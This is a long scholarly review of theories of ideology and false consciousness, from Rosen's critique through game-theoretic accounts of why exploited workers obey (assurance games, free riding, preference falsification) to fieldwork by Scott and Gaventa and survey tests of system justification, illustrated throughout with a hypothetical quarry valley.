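Rosen says that even someone who grants the first claim should doubt the move to the third. People may put up with a social order without misjudging it, just as hostages may obey a lone gunman because they cannot agree on when to rush him. The move from the third claim to the fourth is just as doubtful. If the quarrymen wrongly believe that heaven rewards patience with landlords, they may have learned it in a chapel that is older than the quarry. The belief would suit the quarry's owner, but neither he nor the quarry would have produced it.

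Some Marxists reply that rulers naturally form ideas that suit them and spread those ideas through the schools and newspapers they control. Rosen thinks this reply contains two theories, since interests explain what a quarry owner believes, while exposure to the newspaper explains what his quarrymen believe. If interests shape ideas, the quarrymen should have formed some of their own before the newspaper reached them. Rosen finds it unsurprising that people who gain from a social order come to believe in it, but the difficulty is to explain why those who lose by it agree.

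Rosen finds that famous twentieth-century theorists also leave out this argument. Althusser asks how capitalist society secures its own continuation, but takes for granted that it does. Foucault gives up on truth, and therefore on false consciousness, but still writes that society needs people to produce a certain kind of truth in order to function. Habermas, in an essay on technology, says that political power needed a new legitimation once the ideal of fair exchange had lost its influence, and concludes that a new one emerged. Rosen's criticism fits that essay but is less fair to *Legitimation Crisis*, where Habermas thought that states might fail to get the legitimation they need.

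Rosen spends much of the 1996 book asking why so many people found the idea of a self-maintaining society believable without argument. His answer is partly that the idea consoled them by making the world seem to make sense. He admits that this may look like a theory of ideology directed at the theory of ideology, but denies that it is one, because he does not claim that any society produced the idea in order to preserve itself.

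### A mechanism in reserve

Philip Pettit published a defence of functional explanation, under the name "virtual selection", in the same year as Rosen's book. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, restates it as an answer to critics who say that functionalists assume a mechanism they cannot identify. He argues that an explanation can show why a pattern of behaviour is resilient, so that it would survive if something disturbed it, without showing why the pattern arose or what has kept it going so far.

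Suppose a pious schoolmaster brought the lesson on gratitude to the valley, and his successors went on teaching it out of habit. The owner has never thought about it. If a new schoolmaster dropped the lesson, his pupils would grow up to argue about the rent, the foremen, who dislike argument, would refuse to hire them, and parents would complain until the lesson came back. The lesson's benefit to the owner has not yet affected whether it is taught, because no one has dropped it. But that benefit helps explain why the lesson is hard to get rid of.

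This is a use for functional explanation, and it matters to a critic who wants to change the valley, because it would mean that replacing the schoolbook is not enough. But Rosen asked a different question. He defined ideology as false consciousness whose *presence* is explained by society's needs, and in this story its presence is explained by a pious man and a habit. The critic still needs evidence, though of another kind. She has to find a time when the lesson lapsed, perhaps a year when the schoolmaster was ill, and see whether anything brought it back.

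### Whether there is a puzzle at all

Rosen took his starting question from the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who wondered why most hungry people do not steal and most exploited workers do not strike. Finlayson (2014), in *On Mountains and Molehills*, thinks this is hardly a mystery to anyone who has considered joining a political struggle. Some people have moral objections to stealing or striking. Others do not know how to organise, or reasonably fear what will happen to them, because those who act first usually suffer most. She adds that nobody finds it strange that many objects lie on tables, even though unsupported objects fall.

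Reich asked the narrower question of why masses of people tolerated or embraced regimes like that of the Nazis, and he attributed this to sexual repression.

Finlayson is persuasive about open rebellion. Sincere support for the powerful is harder to account for, because fear of eviction explains why a quarryman keeps quiet better than it explains why he praises the owner to his wife. She allows that some such cases may remain and thinks false consciousness is a good candidate to explain them. Surveys and fieldwork are needed to find out how common they are in real societies.

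Finlayson also denies that the theory of ideology exists to explain obedience. Marx shows no sign of having puzzled over obedience, and he expected the workers to rise soon. Later Marxists did puzzle over it, but because a particular prediction about a particular class had failed. Finlayson sees the theory as part of a theory of history, and as a general account of how people's ideas depend on material interests. It might help to explain why British women waited so long for equal voting rights, or why a colleague rejects evidence of a kind that usually convinces him. She agrees that it would count against the theory if it played no part in explaining obedience, but she regards explaining obedience as one of the theory's consequences rather than its purpose.

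Rosen himself explains obedience by what perfectly rational people would do when each hopes that others will take the risks. Finlayson objects that this shows only that false beliefs are not strictly needed to explain obedience, which nobody should have doubted, since magic beans could explain it too. She wants to know which explanation is likely for real people, who are frightened, confused and only partly selfish.

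Her other complaint is that writers on ideology tend to pick workers as their examples. Marx's targets included philosophers and economists, among them Jeremy Bentham, whom he insulted freely. She thinks Rosen is wrong to say that Marx portrayed workers as passive victims. If anything, she finds educated people harder to understand. They have time to reflect, and some are paid to, yet they keep producing elegant defences of their own advantages while thinking of themselves as champions of the oppressed.

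Finlayson then suggests that Rosen's approach may itself be ideological, because it fits a picture of human beings as selfish calculators that is convenient for defenders of capitalism. She does not allege a conspiracy. She compares her suggestion to the work of Noam Chomsky and Edward Herman, who traced slanted news to political interests without supposing that journalists set out to deceive. But Chomsky and Herman had newspapers, owners and advertisers to study. Finlayson shows that the approach suits certain interests, and infers that this would help explain why philosophers use it. Elster objected to this inference. Philosophers may have borrowed the economists' models simply because the models are clear and easy to teach.

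Her own definition of false consciousness requires a functional explanation, so she needs the loop as much as Cohen did. She says that Rosen's arguments on this point also fail but that she has no space to show it, so her paper leaves his main argument unanswered.

### Why people might want to believe it

Elster had also asked why the ruling ideas should be the ideas of the ruling class, a question Kogelmann (2025) calls the origin puzzle in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*. It is hard to see why a quarryman would adopt a misleading outlook that helps to keep him down when he could adopt a sounder one that is better for him. The usual answer, which Kogelmann finds in Marx and in recent philosophers such as Ann Cudd and Denise Meyerson, is that the quarryman encounters only the misleading outlook, because the rulers own the schools, churches and newspapers. Kogelmann accepts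 that they may own them, but denies that this is enough to explain why people believe what they hear.

Suppose rich men own two newspapers, and both print that the rich deserve their wealth. If many readers would rather read the opposite, one owner can win them by printing it. The rich as a class may benefit if both papers print the same message, but each owner can make money by switching, just as a firm in a price-fixing ring can by cutting its prices. Kogelmann therefore concludes that if every newspaper prints that the rich deserve their wealth, readers must already be inclined to like that message. The argument depends on competition, so it weakens Marx's explanation in a country with dozens of publishers, but it has little force in the valley, where one man owns the only paper, or in a state that licenses every press.

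Kogelmann also cites studies of propaganda, which seems mostly to strengthen the views people already hold. One study found that in parts of Germany with a history of anti-Semitism, better access to radio, the Nazis' main means of persuasion, was associated with more anti-Semitism. Where there was no such history, an increase of one standard deviation in radio availability was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations of Jews and 45 percent fewer letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*. Another study found that in Ukraine in 2014, Russian television helped pro-Russian candidates in areas that already leaned their way but hurt them in precincts where they had won less than 30 percent of the vote at the previous election. In the United States in 2000, access to Fox News raised support for George W. Bush by 2.6 percent among Republicans and lowered it by 0.5 percent among Democrats.

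These studies are good evidence about how broadcasts affect people who have already formed their views, but they do not show where those views came from. A theorist of ideology can say that people in villages with a history of anti-Semitism learned it from generations of sermons and schoolbooks. To test that claim, a researcher would have to follow children through different schools, which would take much longer than comparing radio reception.

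Kogelmann's own solution is that people believe the ruling ideas because they benefit from believing them. He means sincere belief, whereas a quarryman who wants to keep his house need only pretend to believe.

Belief can protect a person's self-respect. It hurts people to think that their interests always come second to someone else's or that they are being used, and to imagine the life they might have had. A woman who gave up her career for her children may be spared the thought that her interests always come second if she believes that her place was always in the home. A quarryman who believes that the order of the valley is natural and could not have been otherwise is spared imagining the life he might have had.

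Belief can also help people make the best of bad circumstances. Kogelmann draws on the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole for this point. Only 29 percent of Americans think the poor are trapped in poverty, compared with 60 percent of Europeans, and 30 percent of Americans think luck determines income, compared with 54 percent of Europeans. Actual mobility differs much less. Between 1984 and 1999, 34 percent of Americans in the middle fifth of incomes rose to one of the top two fifths, as did 31 percent of Germans. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people without much of a safety net have to work hard to stay out of poverty, and find this easier if they believe effort is rewarded. People who believe this then vote for a small safety net, which leaves the next generation with the same reason to believe it.

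This is something like the loop that Elster asked for. The belief has an effect that preserves the conditions in which it is useful, and nobody has to plan it. The model shows that such a loop could exist, but not how much of the difference between the continents it explains. The rich may gain from low taxes, but they play no part in the loop, since Americans would hold the belief because it helps to motivate them. The same model explains why Europeans believe in luck and keep their generous welfare states, so a belief can sustain itself in this way without sustaining domination.

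Even when such a belief helps keep an unjust order going, one person does himself little harm by holding it. Kogelmann compares him to the driver of a wasteful car. If everyone drives one, the planet warms, but each driver adds almost nothing to the warming and enjoys the car.

Kogelmann argues that a belief's usefulness can lead people to hold it through motivated reasoning, in which they look for evidence in favour of what they would like to believe and avoid the rest. People at risk of Huntington's disease, which is incurable, seldom take the test for it. Those who have not taken it underestimate their risk and plan as if they had none, while those who learn that they carry the disease change their plans. People still respond to evidence they cannot avoid, and this limits what an oppressed person can believe. Slaves in the American South could not have thought that the law treated everyone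 alike, and neither could women whom the law barred from voting. But such a woman might persuade herself that the different roles of men and women were natural, because it is very unclear what evidence would count against that.

If Kogelmann is right, the critic has a practical problem and a moral one. The men who most need to hear her will avoid her class, and he admits that he does not know how she should reach them. Suppose she persuades twenty of them anyway. Unless their support is decisive, the owner stays, and the men have lost a belief that comforted them. They may benefit later if enough others change their minds, but she cannot promise that. Kogelmann leaves open whether she should keep quiet, noting that some people might prefer the truth even then, or take some pride in having seen it.

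### Between pathology and pay-off

Rosen thinks the classical theory of ideology has no future, but he does not conclude that illusion plays no part in politics. He separates the question of why people obey, which may be answerable without appeal to illusions, from the question of why they are so often irrational. He thinks liberal philosophers have neglected the second question. They inherited the nineteenth-century hope that fair institutions would produce reasonable citizens, though the events of the twentieth century gave them little reason to keep it.

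Rosen places a successor theory between two accounts he calls "pathology" and "pay-off". According to the first, human beings are irrational by nature. This is partly true, but it cannot explain why their irrationality has varied so much from one society to another. According to the second, people adopt illusions because they benefit from them. Rosen objects that, in the long run, people usually do better by seeing things correctly. A gambler may feel happier if he believes that the roulette wheel will stop at his number, but he would be foolish to bet on it.

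Kogelmann's theory is a pay-off theory, and the roulette wheel threatens it less than Rosen's objection suggests. A gambler who is wrong loses his own money, but a quarryman who is wrong about the fairness of the valley loses very little by his mistake, since the valley would be the same if he alone saw it clearly. Political illusions may be common partly because each person who has them loses so little by them.

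Rosen thinks that both accounts are partly right, and that between them lie people's attempts to make sense of their situation with the ideas of their time. He names Nietzsche, Hans Blumenberg, Paul Tillich and Charles Taylor among the writers who have explored this, along with *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. His own subject is the belief that a person is mature and happy only when reason controls desire. He thinks this belief affects what people are like because they understand themselves through it. A quarryman who is proud of never losing his temper with the foreman may be a small example. Perhaps nobody taught him this for the owner's sake, and it may bring him no comfort, but it is part of what he thinks a grown man is. Rosen does not explain in his sketch how such an outlook spreads, but since he no longer claims that it exists to preserve the social order, he does not have to find Elster's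 loop.

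## Obedience without false belief

The hostages in Rosen's comparison could overpower the lone gunman if they rushed him together. But he will probably shoot whoever stands up first, and nobody can whisper a plan while he is watching. He does not need the hostages to think well of him, as long as none of them can count on the others.

This explanation of obedience competes with the theory of ideology because it does not say that the people who obey have made a mistake.

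### The price of striking

Suppose all the quarrymen think the owner unjust, and each is deciding whether to strike for higher pay. If enough of them strike, the strike succeeds and each striker gains 10 units of well-being. If too few strike, the owner evicts the strikers and each loses 20. A man who stays at work neither gains nor loses.

Let *p* be the chance, as the quarryman sees it, that enough others will strike. Striking is then worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20 to him on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than two thirds.

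A man who puts the chance at 50 percent expects to lose 5 by striking, so he goes to work. If his neighbours think the same, they go to work too, and next year they all remember that nobody struck. At 60 percent he still expects to lose 2, but at 70 percent he expects to gain 1. His opinion of the owner is the same in every case. If all the men put the chance at 70 percent, they would all walk out and find that they had been too pessimistic.

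Striking in a large group can also reduce what each man loses if the strike fails. The owner can evict ten men, but he may not be able to replace two hundred. If a striker who expects a crowd would lose only 5 in a failed strike, he will join whenever the chance of success is above one third.

Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. It has two outcomes that can last, one in which everybody strikes and one in which nobody does. Each is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no one can do better by changing his behaviour if the others don't change theirs. The men would all prefer that everybody strike, but a man who strikes alone loses his house.

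Now suppose that the owner has to pay the new rate to everyone, not only the strikers. A man who stays at work during a successful strike gets the raise without losing any wages, so he gains 12, while each striker still gains 10. He is better off by 2 for staying at work if the strike succeeds without him, and by 20 if it fails. Striking is worth it for him only if his joining is likely to decide whether the strike succeeds, which it almost never is among several hundred workers. Everyone can reason this way, so nobody strikes, and they all miss a gain of 10. This is the *free-rider problem*, and it has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does.

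A meeting at which everyone promises to strike could be enough in the assurance game, since each man wants to keep his promise if the others keep theirs. The free-rider case needs a different remedy, because there he would rather break his promise, and the more he trusts his neighbours, the safer he feels leaving the strike to them.

Another problem with the free-rider argument is that if it described everyone, strikes and revolutions would hardly ever happen, but there have been many of both. A defender of Rosen's view therefore needs to explain why people sometimes act together as well as why they usually do not.

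### Hidden dissent and sudden revolt

The hostages know that they all want to get out, but the quarrymen may not know what their neighbours want. Each man praises the owner in public because he is afraid, hears his neighbours do the same, and assumes they mean it. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), calls this *preference falsification*, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. A man who does this knows his own mind, so he is not a victim of false consciousness. But he is wrong about what his neighbours think, and his own praise misleads them in the same way.

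Kuran's account also explains why a revolt can come without warning. People differ in how many others must act before they will. Suppose that in a crew of ten quarrymen, one will walk out alone, two will walk out once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others to go first, respectively. The first man walks out and nobody follows.

Then the foreman insults one of the two men who were waiting for two others, and that man now needs only one. He joins the man at the gate. Two men outside are enough for the third to join, three are enough for the fourth, and so on until all ten are out. Only one man changed, and only slightly, so a visitor who had questioned the crew the week before would probably have called it contented. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including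 many of the dissidents.

The same reasoning makes the theory of hidden dissent hard to test. Before a walkout, workers have reason to hide their anger, and afterwards they have reason to exaggerate it, since nobody wants to be known for having sided with the owner. A researcher who attributes every case of quiet obedience to hidden dissent has no better evidence than one who attributes it to false consciousness, unless she can find out what people say when it is safe to speak.

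### Heath and Sankaran against the critics of ideology

If people put up with a bad situation because resisting alone would hurt them too much, telling them that it is bad may not help. Joseph Heath's *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior* (2000) argues that people can rationally act against their own interests, and can rationally refuse to stop even after somebody has pointed this out. For example, a quarryman might tear down a union poster, and so look loyal to an owner he hates, because the owner evicts the whole street when one man on it joins the union.

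Heath prefers such explanations for two reasons. First, they are less insulting. People who are told they have been fooled may defend their independence by rejecting the critic's theory altogether. Buchanan (2024), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, finds this reason weak, because psychologists have found irrationality everywhere and a theory of ideology can attribute it to capitalists as well as workers. Second, Heath thinks that false or irrational beliefs do not sustain the vast majority of oppressive practices, so a critic who corrects beliefs is usually working on the wrong problem. Finlayson's objection to Rosen applies here too, since we cannot learn from a model how often oppression lasts without false beliefs.

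Kirun Sankaran's *What's new in the new ideology critique?* (2020) makes a similar objection to recent theorists such as Sally Haslanger, who treat ideologies as sets of shared meanings. People have to agree on meanings to understand one another, so Sankaran takes these ideologies to be conventions, which last because nobody gains by departing from them alone. Suppose the quarrymen take their caps off when the owner passes. They may all find this degrading, but as long as everyone reads a covered head as insolence, the first man to keep his cap on is being insolent, whatever he meant by it.

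Sankaran concludes that the new theories face a dilemma. If they leave out obstacles such as the disadvantage of being the first to change, they cannot explain how societies change. If they include these obstacles, they only repeat, less well, what social scientists already say about conventions.

Footbinding in China is the standard example. A family that left its daughter's feet unbound risked her chances of marriage, whatever the parents thought of the custom. Footbinding had lasted for centuries, but according to a sociologist's figures cited by Sankaran, its rate in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. This decline fits a convention that collapses once enough families abandon it, but the figures don't show why the first families did.

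Costly customs can change gradually. Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, also explain duelling, footbinding and conspicuous consumption by pressure to conform, but they note that such customs usually come in many versions. If so, the quarrymen might go from taking off their caps to touching the brim, and then to nodding, without anyone needing much courage.

### Barrett's reply

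Barrett (2023), in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, accepts the game theory but rejects the conclusion Heath and Sankaran draw from it. They assume that a critic can only tell people that they are in a bad equilibrium. But whether a situation is an equilibrium depends on what people want and which options they think they have. If these rest on false beliefs, correcting the beliefs can change the game.

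He begins with two prisoners who are old friends. The police lie to each about the other until they think they are enemies, and each then prefers to inform, whatever the other does. If they discover the lies, each will again prefer to stay silent as long as the other does. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has then become an assurance game, which both can do well in if each is sure the other will stay silent.

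Suppose the valley's newspaper has taught the slate splitters that the rockmen are idlers who deserve what they get. A critic corrects this, and a splitter would now be ashamed to take a raise that the rockmen had lost wages for. If the shame makes staying at work during a successful strike worth 7 to him instead of 12, he would rather join the strike and gain 10. He is no longer a free rider, but he will strike only if the chance that enough others will join him is above 87 percent. If the critic can also show that the owner is less powerful than he pretends, so that the splitter would lose 5 instead of 20 in a failed strike, the threshold falls to 62.5 percent.

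The splitter already knew that the owner is unjust, so he doesn't learn this from either correction. Barrett admits that such corrections may not be enough, since the shame might count as only 1, or the owner might be as strong as he looks.

In Barrett's example of a changed set of options, two party leaders disagree about a poor, predominantly Black neighbourhood. Both attribute its poverty and crime to the nature or culture of its residents. One wants a welfare bill and the other a harsher crime bill, but neither will accept the other's bill, so nothing passes. If they learn that the cause is a lack of opportunity, they can see a third option, a bill to expand opportunities, which each ranks second. The first leader proposes it and the other accepts. Nobody has to organise a crowd, because a legislature already exists to make joint decisions.

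Critique can also work where people choose more or less separately. In another of Barrett's examples, a wife stays at home because she believes paid work would make her even more miserable. If she reads Betty Friedan and changes her mind, she can look for a job without waiting for every other wife to do so. Many women will hesitate to go first, but some may follow once 30 percent of women have jobs, others at 31 percent, and so on. A critic who persuades a few may start a cascade like the one in the quarry crew.

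Barrett calls these examples highly simplified, and they show what criticism can do but not how often it does it. He and Sankaran mostly agree about the facts of footbinding and female genital cutting. Families stopped by making carefully planned joint pledges, as one would expect from Sankaran's account. But Barrett points out that people had often held false beliefs about what the practices did to the body, or had thought the practices natural and unalterable. Parents who believed this would have had no reason to sign a pledge, though they still needed one after they stopped believing it.

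He adds that each man must also know that the others have changed their minds. A critic who persuaded every man in the valley separately, in his own kitchen, might still see them all go to work on Monday. She would do better to have the burial club hold a secret ballot on the rent and read out the result.

### What false consciousness can still explain

A hostage who is waiting for the others to move has already decided that he wants to escape. According to Buchanan, ideology can keep people from reaching that decision in any of three ways. They may think the social order is natural and therefore unchangeable, they may not see that it wrongs them, or they may think they are too weak to change it. A quarryman who believes that some families are born to own quarries will not consider whether a strike could succeed. The third belief may be true, however, in which case the person who holds it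 does not have false consciousness and is in the same position as the hostage.

Buchanan also thinks that ideologies help to explain why people do revolt. A moral commitment can lead a person to ignore the costs, or to act without waiting for others. He borrows the French writer Georges Sorel's example of a revolutionary soldier who dies smiling while his comrades climb over his body into the breach. He also cites experiments in which people with moral motives cooperate where selfish people would not. This helps to explain the revolts that the free-rider argument leaves unexplained, but Buchanan is using "ideology" in the descriptive sense, and the soldier's beliefs need not be false.

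People may also join a revolt without believing in it. Buchanan imagines a Vietnamese village in 1968. The Vietcong threaten to kill everyone unless the village supplies young men and hides weapons, and the next day American troops threaten to destroy the village if anyone helps the Vietcong. A visitor could not tell what the villagers thought of either side from which one they helped.

So neither explanation is likely to hold in every case. *Ideology vs. Collective Action*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, argues that attempts to show that either is fatally flawed have failed, and that researchers should decide between them case by case. In the valley, the two explanations predict different things. If fear keeps the men at work, then a strike fund, secure leases or news of their neighbours' anger should get them out, and a lecture on the owner's profits should not. If they think his rule is fair,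 the lecture might work and the strike fund would go unused.

Feigned agreement can also lead to sincere agreement. Kuran argued that when people hide what they think, they deprive everyone else of the facts and arguments they would have offered, and that in time some objections no longer occur to anyone. A quarryman who is afraid of losing his house praises the quarry's owner at supper for twenty years. His son, who has never heard anything else, may sincerely believe the praise.

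## Evidence on whether the disadvantaged accept the order they live under

Going to work does not show whether people accept the order they live under, because theorists use false consciousness, fear and resignation alike to explain it. A quarry worker who believes his father's praise of the owner and one who only repeats it will both go to work. Still, according to Dissident Voice's summary of an argument by the political scientist James Scott, liberal pluralists take a lack of protest as a sign that the lower classes are satisfied, while some Marxists conclude that the upper classes have persuaded them.

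An observation helps a critic choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the quarrymen believe in the owner and that they fear him. If both groups would go without a strike in nineteen years out of twenty, a year without a strike leaves the odds even. But suppose believers praise the owner at home on eight evenings in ten, and frightened men do so on two in ten. If she overhears a man praising the owner at supper, the odds are four to one that the man believes in him.

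Scott, in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), thinks that even the most faithful compliance does not show whether people support an order or have grudgingly resigned themselves to it. He thinks a researcher who wants to show support needs independent evidence that the people who obey largely share the values of the people they obey, and must collect it where the powerful constrain them least.

What people say when it is safe to speak helps to separate belief from pretence. It does not separate fear from resignation, since frightened and resigned people may both curse the owner in private. A secure lease might lead a frightened person to strike, but it would not move a resigned one, who thinks nothing would come of it. News of a successful strike in the next valley might persuade the resigned person to join one.

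### English workers and Appalachian miners

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner tested the dominant ideology thesis, which many readers find in Marx, against historical research on feudal, early capitalist and modern societies in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They concluded that the ideas of the ruling class had mostly persuaded its own members, rather than the people they ruled. For example, medieval ideas about honour and inheritance helped landed families keep their estates intact, but had little relevance to peasants, who had no estates.

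One of their cases is the English working class in the decades just after 1850, when it was unusually quiet. Scott reports that they found no sign of effective indoctrination or moral approval among these workers. The workers accepted capitalism and its classes simply as a fact.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the thesis as a general law. It is weaker evidence about individual workers, because most of them left no record of what they thought, which may partly explain the lack of evidence that they approved. Scott also cites a study by Alier, who found that farm labourers in Andalusia held values that would have led them to act against the great estates. Alier could identify what held them back, which was control by the authorities in the provincial capital and Madrid and their memory of the period after 1936, when the Spanish Civil War began.

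John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is about the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee where outside companies owned the land and the minerals. Gaventa asks why people in such an unequal place so often did nothing, and he looks for an explanation deeper than fear. He follows the valley from the building of the company towns, through the protests of 1929 to 1933 and their suppression, to local elections and a reform movement in the miners' union.

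Gaventa took his idea of power from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who held that a powerful group can win an open dispute, keep an issue from being raised, or influence what people want so that no dispute arises. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (2018), Gaventa repeats his conclusion that power in its extreme form can lead people to accept an unjust order and even defend it.

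In a passage that Scott quotes, Gaventa calls the miners' resignation "not irrational", because repeated failure had taught it to them. A man whose father was fired in 1931 for joining a union has learned something true about the company. But if the company weakens and nobody dares to test it, he would go on believing the lesson after it had become false. That is one form of false consciousness, even though no schoolbook or newspaper had deceived him and he might never have thought the company's rule fair.

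### A Malaysian village

Scott did fieldwork from 1978 to 1980 in a rice-growing village of seventy households, which he calls Sedaka, in the Malaysian state of Kedah. New farming methods had changed relations between its richer and poorer families, and combine harvesters had taken over work the poor used to do for wages. Scott wanted to know whether the poor accepted the richer families' account of these changes. His book argues that theories of false consciousness and hegemony are mistaken.

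James Scott listened to the same Malaysian villagers in different company. When the labourer Pak Yah sat on his steps with other poor men who supported the opposition party, they spoke differently than they would have in front of a better-off villager from the ruling party. In public the poor flattered and deferred to richer villagers because they needed work and loans.

The villagers were resigned to the combines because they had tried to stop them and failed. They told Scott that protest made no difference. He takes this as a realistic judgement about machines already in the fields. It does not mean they approved of the machines.

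Scott also noticed that villagers never brought up land reform. When he did, almost all of them were enthusiastic, and they often said that ten *relong* (a local measure of land) of paddy was enough for a rich family to live on comfortably. A visitor might have taken their silence for acceptance of how land was distributed, but no party or official had ever proposed land reform to them, so they spent their time trying to get a decent tenancy. He points out that nobody would have heard French peasants in 1788 discussing which châteaux to sack the next year. They probably had opinions about the aristocracy that fitted what they later did.

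Scott also responds to the claim that people accept an order because it seems natural. He points out that farmers regard the weather as unavoidable without thinking it just, and that they curse it and perform rituals to change it. If the quarrymen think of the price of slate as they think of rain, they need not think it fair. But the belief could still keep them from asking who sets their wage, so this is a better argument against the idea that they approve of the order than against the idea that they are mistaken about it.

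The sociologist Barrington Moore argued that people who have to pretend at all times may become what they pretend to be, and cited the extreme case of Nazi concentration camps, where some prisoners adopted the guards' values. Scott stresses that only some did, and that slaves, serfs and wage labourers had far more life of their own than the prisoners. Historians of the American South have found that slaves preached liberation among themselves and defended theft from their masters.

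Talk among friends has pressures too. The men on Pak Yah's steps depended on one another for favours and belonged to the same party, so a man who admired the rich might have kept quiet. Scott acknowledges that every conversation is constrained and says he is comparing degrees of constraint. A villager may also agree with Scott, a visiting American, about land reform partly to please him. But the poor had much more to gain from pleasing their employers, so what they said behind their employers' backs is still better evidence of what they believed.

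Private complaints can also leave much of the order unquestioned. Suppose the quarrymen grumble in the pub that the present owner neglects their roofs, while his grandfather mended them. They are judging him by what a good owner should do, without questioning that he owns the houses. Scott reports that some attitudes in the slave quarters were compatible with slavery continuing. A researcher who finds anger at the owner still has to ask whether the men object to him or to anyone owning all the houses.

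### Where Gaventa and Scott disagree

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott generalised from Sedaka. He used *public transcript* for what the weak and the powerful say to each other openly, and *hidden transcript* for what each group says out of the other's hearing. Economists describe a similar split in their work on preference falsification, but Scott was interested in the shared culture that grows up in the hidden transcript, with its own jokes, stories and standards.

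Scott criticised Gaventa for starting from the wrong question. In a passage that Gaventa reproduces, Scott writes that powerless people have very often acted as if their situation could change when a sober reading of history would have told them it could not. He therefore thinks we need to explain why they "exaggerate their own power". Rosen, who also denied that societies reliably produce the beliefs they need, could use this as evidence, since a social order does not need beliefs that lead its members into hopeless rebellions.

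Gaventa calls this one of the most useful criticisms of his book. He concedes that someone who asks why people are quiet may miss what they are doing, and he lists groups in the region that have fought destructive mining or unequal taxes or set up community land trusts. Two of these groups grew out of small groups in communities that mining companies controlled. But he thinks Scott's question has a drawback too, because a researcher who looks for resistance may celebrate small acts without asking whether they achieve anything.

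Scott and Gaventa agree that domination can produce resignation without approval, and in 1985 Scott cited Gaventa's Appalachian study as a case of it. They disagree about whether domination can also change what people think is right. Scott considers this unlikely wherever people can talk among themselves. He notes that a village of one class under an outside landlord is especially well placed to do so, since the whole village is a safe place to talk. That describes much of the Clear Fork Valley, so if Gaventa is right that some people there came to defend the companies, Scott's view has difficulty explaining it.

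The valley's later politics do not show whether its residents accept the order they live under. When Gaventa first worked there, it was a union area, and many homes had pictures of Franklin Roosevelt, John Kennedy or the union leader John L. Lewis. In 2016 Donald Trump won about 80 percent of the vote in its four counties. An election result does not show why people voted as they did, so a critic who disapproves of that vote cannot infer false consciousness from it alone. Gaventa objects that commentators who explained Trump's support by cultural stereotypes overlooked widespread resistance in the same region.

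### System justification

Psychologists have asked far more people similar questions. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji began this research with *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness* (1994). According to Dohmen (2024), Jost wanted to make the Marxist concepts of ideology and false consciousness useful to experimental psychology.

Jost and Banaji start from a problem with psychologists' assumption that people use stereotypes to justify themselves or their own group. If that were so, groups in different positions should hold different stereotypes, and nobody should have a low opinion of their own group. But a 1982 study found that Hispanic and black Americans held roughly the same stereotypes of one another as white Americans held of them. Other studies had found members of low-status groups who shared degrading views of themselves, though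 critics disputed the methods of some of this research.

Jost and Banaji propose that people also justify the system, finding reasons for existing arrangements "even at the expense of personal and group interest". They draw on experiments such as one by Curt Hoffman and Nancy Hurst, who described two imaginary groups, one made up mostly of people who raised children and the other mostly of people who worked in the city. Participants credited each group with a temperament to suit its work, although the individual members they read about had similar personalities. Someone who sees quarrymen carrying and owners counting might likewise conclude that quarrymen are born to carry.

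If the belief arises this way, nobody has to teach it, and it can arise whether or not it helps the owner. But the 1994 paper is a selective review of earlier studies, so it makes the idea plausible without testing it.

Jost and Banaji, unlike Engels, define false consciousness as holding beliefs that are contrary to one's interest and so help keep oneself or one's group at a disadvantage. Their definition does not specify whether the beliefs are false or where the person thinks they came from. A quarryman who stays at work because he correctly believes that most strikes fail might meet it if a strike this year would have succeeded. Evidence that people hold such beliefs is therefore not enough to show that they are deluded.

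### Do the worst off defend the system most?

A few years later, Jost, Pelham and colleagues (circulated 2001, published 2003) made the boldest claim. They predicted that the people with the worst jobs and houses would sometimes defend the system more than the people who gain from it. They relied on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash. A quarryman who puts up with the order in his valley but thinks it cheats him can relieve the discomfort by deciding that it is fair. On this account, the worst-off sometimes defend the system most because they have the most to explain to themselves.

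"Social Inequality and the Reduction of Ideological Dissonance on Behalf of the System" (Jost et al., 2003) used national surveys in the United States to test whether disadvantaged people are more likely than others to defend the existing order. Poorer respondents and African Americans were more likely than others to favour limits on the rights of citizens and journalists to criticise the government. In the poorest group, more than 80 percent agreed that large income differences are necessary to get people to work hard. The paper concludes that those who suffer most under the existing order are the least likely to question it.

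The surveys did find some surprising opinions, but these are only indirect evidence of approval. A poor man may think that people work hard only for money and still think his own wage is an insult. Someone may want limits on criticism of the government because he dislikes journalists.

Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the claim on a much larger sample of 151,794 respondents. The data came from two long-running American surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Surveys, and from the World Values Survey. He compared people of higher and lower status, across years and countries, on measures of legitimacy that included trust and confidence in institutions such as the government, the police and the banks.

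On average, the effect was either practically zero or reversed, with people of higher status more likely to think the system legitimate. Brandt also looked for the effect in two kinds of country where dissonance should be greatest. In very unequal countries there is most to justify, and in countries with civil liberties people can't tell themselves that they have no choice. In both, the evidence was weak, null or contrary. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists his test as the only replication of the original paper, and a failed one. A few other surveys have found the effect, but more have found that support for the system rises with advantage.

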